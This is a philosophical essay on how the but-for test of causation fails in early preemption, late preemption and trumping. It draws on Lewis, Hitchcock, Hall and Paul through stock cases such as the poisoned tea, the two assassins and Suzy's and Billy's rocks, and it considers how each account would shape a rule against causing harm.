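# Early, late and trumping preemption: three ways a but-for test of causing harm fails

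## The but-for test and the problem of a waiting backup

Under the but-for test, one event caused another only if the second would not have occurred without the first. Lawyers and philosophers use the test, and in ordinary cases it gives the answer that anyone would give. Suppose Ann poisons Oscar's tea, and he drinks it and dies. If she had not poisoned the tea, Oscar would have lived, so her act passes the test, and she caused his death.

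Now suppose that Ben has put a different poison in the same tea. Ann's poison neutralises Ben's and then kills Oscar. Ann plainly killed him, but if she had left the tea alone, Ben's poison would have killed him instead. By the but-for test, Ann did not cause the death. Neither did Ben, since without his poison Oscar would have died just as he did. The philosopher David Lewis discussed a case with this structure in lectures he wrote between 1968 and 1970, as Beebee (2022) recounts in *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation*.

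Ben's poison is a backup, meaning that it did not kill Oscar but would have if the other poison had been absent. Philosophers call such cases preemption and distinguish three patterns: early preemption, late preemption and trumping. The but-for test fails in all three, but they need separate names because a repair that works for one may not work for another.

### The test as a counterfactual

Courts used the but-for test long before philosophers took it seriously. Beebee quotes a 1909 version by the legal scholar Joseph Bingham, who counted a condition, force or omission as a cause of a state of affairs if that identical state would not have come about but for its contribution. Legal textbooks of the time routinely stated the rule along with its main defect, that it fails in cases with two sufficient causes. Most philosophers then explained causation by regularity, holding that effects of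 a certain kind always follow causes of a certain kind. But David Hume had already stated the but-for idea in the eighteenth century: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

Lewis took up Hume's remark in 1958, at about seventeen, in a term paper for his first philosophy course. He wrote that to ask whether throwing a stone caused a window to break is to ask whether someone threw the stone, whether the window broke, and whether it would have broken without the throw. His teacher, Jerome Shaffer, answered with the counterexample of a book that rests on a table and is also held by a rope from the ceiling. The book would stay where it is if either one alone were removed, so on Lewis's account neither the table nor the rope keeps it up. Lewis had not anticipated the problem, and he was still revising his answer to it four decades later.

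The published theory begins with Lewis (1973), in *Causation*. Write O(c) for the proposition that event c occurs, and A □→ B for the conditional "if A were true, B would be true". Then e depends causally on c when both of these hold:

- O(c) □→ O(e)
- not-O(c) □→ not-O(e)

If c and e both occurred, the conditional from O(c) to O(e) is automatically true, so we only need to check whether e would have occurred without c. This is the but-for test, and it checks for counterfactual dependence.

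The definition needs two restrictions. First, the events must be distinct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) points out, nobody can write "Larry" without writing "rr", but writing "rr" does not cause writing "Larry". Second, they must be particular events, not kinds of event, or nobody could ever cause a death. Oscar is mortal and would have died some day without any poison, but that would have been a different death.

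Lewis accepted only half of the but-for test. He held that if e depends on c, then c is a cause of e. But he denied that an effect must depend on each of its causes, and the example of Oscar's tea shows why.

### How to decide what would have happened

The but-for test depends on our being able to say what would have happened, which looks like guesswork. Lewis proposed that A □→ B (if A were true, B would be true) holds when some possible world where A and B are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true and B is not. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone, and closeness is overall similarity. Critics used an example to question which similarities count. Presumably, if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and the signal fails in the wire looks far more like ours than a world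 in ruins does.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied by ranking the respects of similarity. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is matching particular facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is avoiding small, local violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. So one small "miracle" that gets Nixon's finger onto the button is justified, because it preserves the entire past exactly. A further miracle that stops the signal is not, because the match afterwards would still be only rough, with a fingerprint on the button and a slightly warm wire.

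In everyday cases, we apply the ranking by keeping the past as it was until just before the event and making the small change that removes the event. We then let events unfold under the actual laws and check whether the effect still occurs.

The but-for test has to remove an event completely, because the nearest alternative to an event is usually a near-copy with nearly the same effects. Someone who asks what would have happened without Ann's act does not mean to ask what would have happened if she had poisoned the tea a second later. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, therefore has us imagine the event "completely and cleanly excised from history", with no fragment or approximation left behind. Collins, Hall and Paul (2004), in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, ask what should then fill the gap, and whether it should be a vacuum. They observe that in practice people imagine something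 normal in the event's place. For example, two friends who had not been talking would have been reading or sitting quietly. That seems right for Ann, whom we imagine leaving the tea alone rather than reaching for a knife. But it is a rule of thumb, and the choice of replacement can matter a great deal when the question is what somebody ought to have done instead.

The recipe also forbids what Lewis calls a back-tracking argument, which reasons from a changed present to a changed past and then forward again. In an example he borrowed, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis allows that people sometimes talk this way and are right to, but he bars it from judgements of causation.

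The but-for test has to hold the past fixed, because otherwise it can count a mere sign of an event as its cause. Suppose a barometer falls and a storm follows. If we may argue that without the fall the air pressure would have been higher, and that with higher pressure there would have been no storm, then the barometer's fall caused the storm. If we instead hold the past fixed, the pressure is still low, the barometer has failed to register it, and the storm still comes.

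Adam Elga argued in 2000 that Lewis's ranking does not keep the past fixed. Suppose we take the world a few minutes after someone has cracked an egg into a pan, shift a few molecules, and run the laws backwards. Elga argued that the result is a world where nobody cracked the egg but everything after the shift matches our world, with only one small miracle. Collins and colleagues find the argument very persuasive. They add that someone who wants only a theory of causation can fix the past by stipulation, starting from the state of the world at the time of the event, changing it only where the event was, and running the laws forward. The stipulation makes trouble for anyone who wants to allow for time travel, but not for the poisoned tea case.

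If we apply the recipe to Oscar, we leave Ben's poison in the cup, take out Ann's, and let the chemistry run. Oscar dies. As a student, Lewis had tried to keep this question open. In a 1961 paper that Beebee describes, one drug deactivates another and cures a patient, and Lewis thought it legitimate to compare the actual case with one where the other drug is somehow still inactive. The recipe rules that out, because with Ann's poison gone it would take an extra miracle to keep Ben's inert. Oscar would therefore have died without Ann, and the but-for test fails because we cannot infer from this that she did not kill him.

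### Redundant causation

Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, gives the general form of these cases. Events c₁ and c₂ are redundant causes of e if all three events are distinct and occur, e would still have occurred if either c₁ or c₂ had occurred without the other, and e would not have occurred if neither had. So e does not depend on c₁ or c₂ individually, because without one, the other would have been enough. Lewis points out that the larger event made up of both c₁ and c₂ does pass the but-for test, so redundancy never leaves an effect without a cause, though this is less helpful for working out which of two people did the killing.

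A "redundant cause" in this sense need not be a cause. In preemption, one candidate produces the effect and the other does not, as with Ann and Ben. The one that produces it is the preempting cause, and the other is the preempted alternative, or backup. In symmetric overdetermination, nothing distinguishes the candidates. If two bullets pierce a man's heart at the same instant, and either alone would have killed him, we must treat both bullets alike in judging what caused his death.

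Lewis reasonably set the symmetric cases aside, since testing a theory of causation requires cases where we already know the answer. With the two bullets, it is unclear whether each is a cause or neither is, and in 1973 Lewis called such cases "useless as test cases" because he had no firm opinions about them. He later softened this view a little. Martin Bunzl had observed that many stock examples, when examined closely, contain an intermediate event that both candidates bring about together, and Lewis agreed that in those cases both candidates are causes. He left the rest to whichever theory does best on the clearer cases.

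Preemption is one of the clearer cases. Ann's act is a cause and Ben's is not, and a theory of causation has to give both results. The but-for test counts neither act as a cause. Suppose we instead counted anything that was enough for the effect, given the laws and the circumstances. Ann's act would then count, but so would Ben's, even though his poison never harmed anyone. Lewis (2000), in the shorter version of *Causation as Influence*, attributes both errors to treating the preempting cause and the backup alike.

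Not everyone accepts that preemption refutes the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Northcott, who argued in 2021 that we may still identify causation with counterfactual dependence. This is a minority position, and anyone who takes it needs to explain why it seems so obvious that Ann killed Oscar.

### What stops the backup, and when

We can sort the three patterns by asking one question: what stops the backup, and when?

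| Pattern | What stops the backup, and when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | Something in the main process, or a branch of it, before that process is complete | An assassin holds fire on seeing a colleague pull the trigger |
| Late preemption | The effect itself, and nothing before it | Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock gets there |
| Trumping | Nothing, as philosophers usually describe the case; a law or rule makes only the other candidate count | A major and a sergeant shout the same order, and the soldiers obey the major |

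Oscar's tea belongs in the first row, because Ann's poison disables Ben's well before Oscar dies. It would belong in the second row if the two poisons did not interact and Ann's stopped his heart before Ben's could take effect. Then only Oscar's death would prevent Ben's poison from killing him. Such details can be hard to pin down in practice. Lewis imagines that you shoot a man whom seven other gunmen are stalking. He counts this as late preemption only if the others give up when they see the man dead, and only if the death they would have caused a day later would have been the same death.

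In 1986 Lewis recognised only the early and late patterns, and he assumed that a preempting cause always cuts the backup's process short. Jonathan Schaffer's discovery of trumping changed his mind. If preemption can happen without cutting, then "early preemption" and "late preemption" are names for two kinds of cutting. Lewis wrote in 2000 that "early cutting" and "late cutting" would have been better names, but the older ones are still used.

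### A prohibition with the test inside it

A no-harm rule prohibits causing harm, so its reach depends on what "causing" means. Under the but-for test, the rule forbids an act only if the harm would not have happened without it. If Ann and Ben each give Oscar a lethal poison, neither breaks the rule, because the other's poison would have killed him anyway. An agent can also supply her own backup. Suppose Ann, working alone, puts both poisons in Oscar's tea, one after the other. He would have lived if she had added neither, but he would still have died if she had added only one. Neither act therefore breaks the rule when considered separately, even though the two together made the difference to whether he died.

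## Early preemption: the assassin who holds fire

Two assassins, A and B, plan to kill a dictator on a public occasion and agree that one of them will shoot. When he appears, they both take aim. A pulls her trigger and kills him. B sees her pull it and holds his fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this story to illustrate the problem that preemption posed for Lewis in 1973. It gives no times, but the order of events matters, so suppose a bullet takes a full second to reach the dictator.

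| Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | A and B take aim |
| 2.0 | A pulls her trigger in full view of B |
| 2.3 | B takes his finger off his own trigger and gives up for good |
| 2.5 | A's bullet is halfway to the dictator |
| 3.0 | The bullet kills him |

If A had not taken aim, B would have fired at, say, 2.5 seconds, and the dictator would have died at 3.5. (This assumes for now that dying half a second later from a similar bullet would have been the same death.) If B had not taken aim, A's bullet would have killed the dictator at 3.0 seconds, as it actually did. The dictator would have lived only if neither had acted. So his death does not depend on either assassin's act alone, and by the but-for test neither caused it. As with Ann and Ben, the test is right about B, the backup, but wrong about A.

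### A chain of two steps

Lewis's repair uses an event that the story leaves in the background, the bullet in flight at 2.5 seconds.

1. The bullet in flight depends on A's taking aim. If she had not aimed, that bullet would not have been in the air.
2. The death depends on the bullet in flight. By 2.5 seconds B has given up, so if the bullet had not been there, nothing would have killed the dictator.

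Each step from A's aiming to the death passes the but-for test, although the death does not depend on A's aiming. Lewis therefore defined a causal chain as a finite sequence of actual events in which each event after the first depends on the one before. One event is a cause of another if and only if a causal chain leads from the first to the second. A single step is enough for a chain, so this definition keeps every cause that the but-for test finds and adds some that it misses.

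It adds A to the causes of the death and leaves out B. B's taking aim affected a few things, such as where his finger was at 1.9 seconds, but the death depends on none of them. Collins gives a similar example in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands by with a second rock, ready to throw if she doesn't. Each position of Suzy's rock on its way to the bottle can serve as a link between her throw and the shattering, but no such link connects Billy's standing by to the shattering.

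Both steps can hold even though the death does not depend on A's act, because each step involves imagining a different situation. To remove A's aiming, we imagine that she never fires and that B does. To remove the bullet at 2.5 seconds, we imagine that A has fired, B has given up, and the bullet then disappears.

*Causation as Influence* explains the logic behind this. Suppose that if P were true, Q would be, and that if Q were true, R would be. It does not follow that if P were true, R would be. That conclusion requires a stronger second premise, that if P and Q were both true, R would be. With the assassins, the stronger premise is false, because if A had not aimed and her bullet had not been in the air, B would have fired and the dictator would have died.

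### Removing the bullet but not the shot

The second step works only if we remove the bullet and keep everything before it the same. Someone might object that if A's bullet had not been in the air at 2.5 seconds, she must not have fired. B would then have had no reason to give up and would have shot the dictator himself. The death would therefore not depend on the bullet, so the second step would fail and A would again not count as a cause.

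This is back-tracking, which Lewis bars from judgements of causation, and he answered the objection in 1973. He held that without the linking event, the first event would still have occurred and interfered with the backup, but would somehow have failed to produce the linking event. So we are to imagine that A fired, that B saw her fire and gave up, and that the bullet then vanished.

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, finds this exercise strained. In his version, a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. To get the chain, we have to imagine the trainee's bullet "vanishing into thin air", which Hitchcock thinks takes philosophical training. It is strange to need such an exercise to reach a verdict that everyone finds obvious, and Hitchcock uses this point well against chains.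 The strangeness does not show that the answer is wrong, though, since removing any event takes a small miracle.

### Not too early and not too late

Not every event between A's act and the death can serve as the link. Lewis showed why in 1986 with a diagram of neurons. A neuron fires if another neuron stimulates it, unless some neuron inhibits it at the same time. Neurons C₁ and C₂ both fire. The main process runs from C₁ through J, D and M to E. The backup process runs from C₂ to neuron I and would have continued through M to E, but a side branch from J inhibits I, so the backup process stops there.

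To link C₁ to E in two steps, we need an event that depends on C₁ and on which E depends.

| Event | Does it depend on C₁? | Does E depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| J fires | Yes | No: without J, nothing inhibits I, and the backup process makes E fire |
| D fires | Yes | Yes |
| M fires | No: without C₁, the backup process makes M fire | Yes |

The link must come after J and before M, so D or anything else between them will do. J is still a cause of E, because it has its own chain to E through D.

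In the assassins' story, A's pulling the trigger corresponds to J. Without it, B would not see A fire, so he would fire himself. The dictator's heart stopping corresponds to M, because it would have stopped whichever assassin shot him. The gap lies between these two events, in the second when the bullet is in the air.

The encyclopedia places the link after B has held back, which is safe but later than necessary. In Lewis's diagram, the backup process is bound to fail as soon as J fires, even though the side branch has not yet reached it. The bullet at 2.1 seconds would therefore also work as the link. B has not reacted yet, but he has seen A pull the trigger, so he will hold fire even if the bullet vanishes.

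This gap makes a case one of early preemption, and a small change to the story can close it. Suppose B lowers his rifle but keeps watching, and will fire if the dictator is still standing at 3.5 seconds. Taking away A's bullet in mid-flight no longer saves the dictator, because B will then shoot him. Only the death now stops B, so the case has become one of late preemption, where chains don't help. An observer who saw A fire and B lower his rifle might not be able to tell which case it was.

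### Two cases with no gap

Lewis also described two far-fetched ways of closing the gap. In the first, we delete every neuron between J and M and suppose that a law of nature makes M fire a fixed time after J does, with nothing passing between them. An assassin's version would be a gun that has no bullets but stops a man's heart one second after the trigger is pulled. Pulling the trigger comes too early to be the link, the stopping of the heart comes too late, and nothing happens in between. If B sees A use such a gun and gives up, no chain leads from the death back to A.

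The second case has infinitely many backups. The main process disables one of them 128 seconds before the effect, another 64 seconds before, another 32 seconds before, and so on without end. Suppose we try to use an event on the main process one second before the effect as the last link in a chain from the cause. The backup due to be disabled half a second before the effect is still in place, as are infinitely many others, so if we remove our event, one of them brings the effect about. The same is true of an event at any other time before the effect. A chain from the cause can therefore get as close to the effect as we like but never reach it. With any finite number of backups the problem disappears, because an event after the last one is disabled can complete the chain.

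Lewis admitted that, according to common sense, both cases contain a genuine preempting cause, and that it would be better if his theory gave the same result. He did not think this urgent, because both cases conflict with how we think the world works, and our habits of judgement assume that it works that way. He was therefore content to accept whatever the theory implied about them.

That seems reasonable for the infinite backups, since few people can have firm opinions about them, but it is less convincing for the gun without bullets. Nobody needs to know how a gun works to judge that the person who fired it did the killing. Hitchcock claims an advantage for his own account because its verdict is the same whether or not anything travels from the assassin to the victim.

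### The boulder and the hiker

Two chains laid end to end make a longer chain, so on Lewis's definition causation is transitive: if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. Lewis thought causation had to be transitive in any case. An example from an early draft of Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* suggests otherwise. A boulder breaks loose above a mountain trail and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it coming and ducks. The boulder passes over his head, and he walks on.

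If the boulder had not fallen, the hiker would not have ducked. If he had not ducked, the boulder would have hit him and he would not have walked on. By Lewis's definition, then, the fall of the boulder caused him to walk on. Most people find this hard to believe, because the boulder threatened to stop him and he would have walked on without it.

Hitchcock compares our reactions to the two chains. In the assassin case, we are sure that the shot caused the death, even though the chain depends on imagining that the bullet vanishes, which the story never mentions. In the hiker case, the middle event is part of the story and anyone can imagine him failing to duck, yet we deny that the boulder caused him to walk on. If we were responding to chains, we should find the hiker's case easier.

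Some supposed counterexamples to transitivity are less serious. The encyclopedia reports one by Douglas Ehring, in which Jones puts potassium salts in a fire, the flame turns purple, and the flame ignites something nearby. The salts did not cause the ignition. L. A. Paul replies that the salts caused the flame to be purple, whereas the ignition was caused by the flame touching the material. The two links therefore share no middle term, and there is no chain from the salts to the ignition. This reply does not work for the boulder, because the boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking is what saved the hiker.

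*Causation as Influence* discusses a family of such cases as contests between two sides, Black and Red. Black makes a move that would have helped Black if Red had not countered it, but Red counters it and wins. In an example from Hartry Field, Black leaves a bomb outside Red's door, and Red finds it, puts out the fuse and survives. Lewis holds that Black's bomb caused Red's survival, because Red could have won in either of two ways and Black's move determined which one happened. Likewise, the hiker could have walked on undisturbed or after ducking, and the boulder determined which.

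Lewis admits to some ambivalence about this, but he traces it to three mistakes:

- Black's move often prevents an earlier or more direct victory for Red. We then assume that whatever prevents one version of the victory cannot cause another.
- Moves like Black's usually help Black. Boulders usually stop hikers, and we confuse what such things tend to do with what this one did.
- Red would have won without Black's move. But this matters only if an effect must depend on its cause, and anyone who agrees that A killed the dictator has already given that up.

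He also appeals to historians, who in his view trace chains of causes and conclude, without further argument, that the first event caused the last. Over long periods they could hardly do anything else, since nobody can say much about what would have happened otherwise.

Hitchcock has a good answer to the third point, which is the most important. Suppose the trainee had not shot and the supervisor had *still* not shot. The victim would have lived, so the death depends on the trainee's shot if we hold the supervisor's inaction fixed. Holding the duck fixed does not make the hiker's walking on depend on the boulder, because a hiker who ducks when no boulder is falling also walks on. So we can accept that A killed the dictator without accepting that the boulder kept the hiker walking. But this contrast depends on which intermediate events we include in the description, a choice we make explicit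 in a structural causal model.

Hitchcock can also explain why tracing chains usually works for historians. In most chains, the last event depends on the first as well as on the one before it, so tracing the links gives the same answer as the but-for test. The habit is therefore no evidence about the unusual cases where the two methods give different answers.

Hall argues that "cause" covers both production, which is a transitive relation, and dependence, which is not. This fits the examples fairly well. A's bullet travels to the dictator and kills him, whereas the hiker, by ducking, only prevents a collision that would have ended his walk.

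Lewis's verdict on the boulder is coherent, but the main reason to accept it is that his treatment of preemption needs chains, and that reason weakens if another treatment works without them. Hitchcock notes that Lewis's own later theory, from 2000, can handle an ordinary case like the assassins without chains, because small changes in when and how A shoots lead to changes in when and how the dictator dies. Lewis kept chains for harder cases, such as Harry Frankfurt's example of a neuroscientist who stands ready to intervene.

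### A no-harm rule built from chains

If we replace the but-for test in a no-harm rule with stepwise dependence, the rule forbids A's shot, and she can no longer excuse it by pointing to B. B still causes no death, so anyone who wants to hold him responsible needs a separate rule about attempts or conspiracies.

Such a rule has a problem with cases that share the boulder case's structure but end in harm, as the boulder case does not, because walking on is not a harm. In an example by Michael McDermott that Lewis discusses, a person called C will get an electric shock if two switches are in the same position. C's friend Black sees that Red's switch is to the left and moves his own to the right. Red sees this and moves his to the right too, and C gets the shock. Black's move caused Red's, and Red's caused the shock, so Lewis counts Black's failed attempt to protect C among the causes of the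 shock. A rule against causing harm, read strictly, therefore forbids what Black did. If Black had foreseen Red's reply, obeying the rule would have meant leaving his switch alone, even though C would have got the shock anyway.

Lewis might reply that a cause of harm need not be a wrongdoer. In 1973 he said that he wanted "a broad and nondiscriminatory concept of causation" and had nothing to say about how we single out the main cause from the rest. That is a good defence of his theory, but a rule still cannot forbid everything he counts as a cause. It would need a further condition to excuse Black, perhaps one about what he intended or how he changed the risk to C.

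A condition about risk would make a large difference in another of Lewis's cases, from 1986. Two systems can produce the same effect, one much more reliably than the other, and the reliable one is already running. A single switch turns it off and turns the unreliable one on. Suppose the effect is someone's death, with a 90% chance under the reliable system and a 9% chance under the other. An agent throws the switch, and by bad luck the unreliable system works and the person dies.

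She has cut the risk to a tenth of what it was, yet by Lewis's account she caused the death. When chance is involved, he counts one event as depending on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. After the reliable system had shut down, the unreliable one went through a stage that would have been very unlikely if she had not thrown the switch. Without that stage, the death would have been very unlikely too, because the reliable system could no longer cause it. So a chain of dependence runs from her act to the death.

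If the rule covers only acts, she can guarantee that she keeps it by leaving the reliable system running, which makes the death ten times as likely. If it also covers omissions, which Lewis accepts as causes, leaving the switch alone is no safer a way to keep the rule. If the reliable system then kills, the death depends on her failure to throw the switch, so she has still broken the rule.

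## Late preemption: two rocks and one bottle

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy throws first, and one second after her throw, her rock hits the bottle and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, but his rock gets there 0.05 seconds later and flies through broken glass.

Suzy plainly broke the bottle. But if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it at 1.05 seconds. The shattering therefore does not depend on her throw, and by the but-for test she did not cause it.

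A chain of dependence doesn't help here. In the version where Billy only stands by, Suzy's rock in mid-flight links her throw to the shattering, because by then Billy is not going to throw. In this version he has thrown, so if we remove Suzy's rock at 0.50 seconds and keep everything before that the same, Billy's rock still breaks the bottle at 1.05. The same is true if we remove her rock at 0.90 seconds, or just before it touches the glass. Her rock being in the air at each of these moments depends on her throw, but the shattering doesn't depend on it. As *Postscripts to "Causation"* explains, the link has to come late enough that the backup can no longer succeed, and here the backup can succeed until the effect itself occurs.

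Billy's rock fails because there is no bottle left to hit. In other cases, somebody sees the effect and stops the backup. Yablo (2000), in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, describes two bowlers, Hit and Miss, and a manager who needs a certain pin knocked down. Both bowlers roll. When the manager sees that Hit's ball has knocked the pin down, he stops Miss's ball to protect the machinery, but he would have let it through if the pin had still been standing. Wherever we stop Hit's ball along the lane, Miss's ball knocks the pin down instead.

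*Irreversible One-Hit and Reversible Sustaining Causation* points out that puzzles about preemption play out differently when an effect can be undone. Suppose Suzy pushes open a door on a spring and lets go, and Billy's hand reaches it a moment later and holds it open. A minute later, the door is open because of Billy. A broken bottle stays broken without anyone's help, so Billy's rock can't play a similar role if it arrives after the bottle has shattered.

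### The man with seven other gunmen after him

Death is irreversible too, and Lewis's example of the stalked man shows why late preemption matters for a rule against harm. You and seven other gunmen are stalking a man. You shoot him on Tuesday morning, and he dies face down with an entry wound in his back. If you had not shot him, one of the others would have done so on Wednesday evening, and he would have died slumped in a chair with an entry wound in his chest. The others give up only when they see him dead.

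Assume for now that this would have been the same death, a day and a half later. Then his death doesn't depend on your shot. It doesn't depend on your bullet in the air either, because the others are still after him at that moment. A no-harm rule built from chains of dependence would therefore permit what you did. But if the others had given up at the sound of your gun, while the bullet was on its way, his death would depend on the bullet, and the bullet on your shot, so the rule would forbid the same shot. It is hard to see why your guilt should depend on whether seven strangers give up before or after he dies.

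The natural objection to this assumption is that a man who dies in a chair on Wednesday surely dies a different death from the one he would have died on Tuesday.

### A different death, a different shattering

Lewis ignored late preemption in 1973 and for many years afterwards because he thought there was an adequate response. If a backup is still unfinished when the effect occurs, then left to itself it would have brought the effect about later. So if we count a later shattering as a different shattering, the one that actually occurred depends on Suzy's throw, and the but-for test gives the right answer without a chain of dependence.

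Lewis calls an event fragile if even a small change in its timing or in how it happened would have made it a different event. If Oscar had escaped poison and died of old age, that would have been a different death by any ordinary standard. But we usually count an event as the same one even if its timing changes by much more than a twentieth of a second. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis mentions a seminar talk that he postponed from October to December instead of cancelling, because he wanted that very event to take place. The bottle's shattering should likewise count as the same event if it is delayed by only 0.05 seconds.

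The stalked man falls in between, and Lewis thought there might be no right answer in his case. People can say that a singer with laryngitis should have postponed a performance, or should have cancelled it and scheduled another, and mean the same thing. Lewis compared the question to whether he was in Silicon Valley when he wrote on the Stanford campus. Every region has exact boundaries, but nobody has decided exactly which region is called "Silicon Valley". Similarly, there are stricter and looser candidates for "the death", and people don't choose between them in ordinary talk.

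To save the but-for test, we would have to make it strict enough to separate 1.00 seconds from 1.05. Even that might not be enough, because in Jovanović's (2025) version, from *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, Billy's rock is only a millisecond behind.

Lewis gave two counterexamples to such strictness. In one, you and seven other members of a firing squad shoot a man. Eight bullets presumably kill him in a minutely different way from seven, so on a very strict standard his death depends on your shot. But suppose a gentle soldier in the squad did not shoot. A ninth bullet would also have made a minute difference, so by the same standard that death would not have occurred if the gentle soldier had fired. He would then be a cause of the death by not shooting, just as you are by shooting, which is absurd.

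Unlike that case, the other counterexample doesn't involve an omission, so the trouble isn't limited to omissions. A man called Boddie eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. Poison passes into the blood more slowly on a full stomach, so the dinner slightly changes when and how he dies. If his death is extremely fragile, the dinner is one of its causes. Lewis could imagine a context where we might agree. The poisoner, pleased that Boddie is dead but horrified at how long it took, might say that without the dinner "this" would not have happened. Otherwise we would say that the poison killed him and the dinner did not.

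So anyone who relies on fragility needs a strict standard to show that the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, and a lenient one to deny that Boddie's death depends on his dinner. Lewis did not rule this out, but he asked for a principle that tells us when to switch, and in 1986 he called the project of finding one "not so much unfinished as unbegun". *Transitivity and Proportionality in Causation* (McDonnell 2015) develops a theory on which the standard for being the same event shifts with context, and suggests that it may help with late preemption. A shifting standard could well explain how we talk, but it is less attractive in a prohibition, because people asking whether you killed the man may disagree about which context they are in.

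A strict standard may also pick out the wrong person because, as Lewis pointed out, a backup can affect when the event happens. Suppose Billy's throw stirs up a slight draught that slows Suzy's rock. The bottle then breaks slightly later than it would have without his throw, so he counts as a cause under the strict standard even though his rock never hit it.

| Situation | When the bottle breaks |
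|---|---|
| Both throw | 1.000 seconds |
| Suzy does not throw | 1.001 seconds |
| Billy does not throw | 0.997 seconds |

Suppose we count two shatterings as different events if they are at least 0.002 seconds apart. Then the actual shattering depends on Billy's throw, because without it the bottle would have broken 0.003 seconds earlier. It does not depend on Suzy's. With a threshold of 0.001 seconds, the shattering depends on both throws, and with a threshold above 0.003 seconds, it depends on neither. No threshold yields the result that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not.

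Peter van Inwagen suggested in 1978 that an event could not have had different causes from the ones it had. On this view, a shattering caused by Billy's rock would have been a different event from the actual one, and we would not have to measure anything to tell them apart. Lewis rejected the idea, partly because it would make the but-for test trivial. Every effect would depend on its causes by definition, and to apply the test to the bottle we would first have to know whose rock broke it. He also thought the idea implausible in itself. A detective who wonders whether this or that caused a particular fire seems to be wondering about a single fire.

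Fragility therefore relies on the delay between the two rocks. The closer Billy's rock follows Suzy's, the stricter our standard must be to count the two shatterings as different events, and the more things like the dinner and the gentle soldiers we wrongly count as causes.

### Making it happen sooner

In 1998 L. A. Paul proposed keeping the delay and dropping the claim about different events. *Causation as Influence* gives her definition. An event E depends causally on a distinct actual event C if and only if, had C not occurred, one of two things would have been true:

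- E would not have occurred at all, or
- E would have occurred later than it actually did.

One event then causes another if a chain of such dependences leads from the first to the second. Even if the bottle's shattering at 1.05 seconds would have been the same event as its shattering at 1.00, Suzy's throw is a cause, because without it the bottle would have shattered later. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it the bottle would still have shattered at 1.00 seconds. The definition also gives the right answer about the stalked man, whether or not Tuesday's death is the same event as Wednesday's. Without your shot he would have died later, but if any of the other gunmen had been absent, he would still have died on Tuesday morning.

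The definition also handles both of Lewis's counterexamples to fragility. Boddie would have died sooner without his dinner, so the dinner does not cause his death. If a ninth bullet had changed the time of the man's death at all, it would have made it earlier, so the gentle soldier doesn't cause the death by holding his fire. The draught isn't a problem either. It delayed the shattering, whereas Suzy's throw hastened it by 0.001 seconds, so only her throw is a cause.

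These results all depend on treating events that hasten an effect differently from events that delay it, and Lewis objected to that. In the usual example of a delaying event, from Jonathan Bennett, rain falls in December and a forest catches fire in February. Without the rain, the forest would have caught fire in January. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bennett holds that it is common sense that the rain caused the delay but did not cause the fire.

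Lewis thought the rain might well have caused the fire. An event that delays an effect often prevents an earlier version of it, and that earlier version would have prevented the later one. If the forest had burned down in January, there would have been little left to burn in February, so by preventing a January fire the rain made the February fire possible. In Lewis's view, we hesitate to call the rain a cause because we ask whether it prevented the fire or caused it, and forget that it could have done both. Bennett defended the distinction between hastening and delaying in 1987 and rejected it a year later.

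Lewis therefore replaced "later than it actually did" with "at a different time", and he reports that Paul accepted the change. The new definition is more even-handed, but it loses much of the benefit of Paul's wording. Boddie would have died at a different time without his dinner, so the dinner is again a cause of his death. Billy's draught also becomes a cause of the shattering. Suppose a surgeon keeps a dying man alive from Tuesday to Friday. Without the operation, the man would have died at a different time, so the surgeon is a cause of his death, and a rule against causing death forbids the operation. Lewis's broad notion of cause can allow for that result, but Paul's original wording is better for anyone writing a rule.

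Even the original wording counts too many things as causes, because trivial things can hasten an effect as well as delay it. Suppose a cook forgets to serve Boddie's dinner, and he eats the poisoned chocolates on an empty stomach. The poison works faster, so the cook's forgetfulness counts as a cause of his death. That is hardly easier to accept than counting the dinner as a cause. Lewis also points out that, in principle, a distant planet makes a tiny difference to the path of Suzy's rock.

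He first replies that we may ignore such differences, just as we may call a box empty with a little dust in it. This works when Suzy's throw makes a difference of 0.05 seconds. But if Billy's rock is close enough behind hers, her throw affects the time no more than the planet does, so we would have to ignore her throw too.

Lewis then falls back on the claim that Suzy's throw, though it may make only a small difference to the shattering, makes a much bigger one than Billy's. He thinks we loosely describe this difference of degree as all or nothing. If Billy's throw made about as much difference as Suzy's, Lewis would call it a joint cause. That is hard to believe in the case of the draught, where Billy's throw changes the time of the shattering by three times as much as Suzy's but only slows down the rock that breaks the bottle. The comparison also depends on which differences we count. Lewis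 went on to count differences in manner as well as time, which led him to his later theory of influence.

### When there is no delay

Removing the main process does not always delay the effect, because the main process may be what makes the backup late. Lewis thought in 1986 that there would always be some delay, however short, unless causes could act instantaneously or backwards in time. He reasoned that a backup still unfinished when the effect occurs would have finished later. But Collins and colleagues describe two signals travelling to a neuron, where the first to arrive also slows the other. Without the first signal, the second would have arrived at exactly the same moment as the first did. The neuron would have fired at the same time and in the same way, so neither fragility nor hastening reveals any direct dependence.

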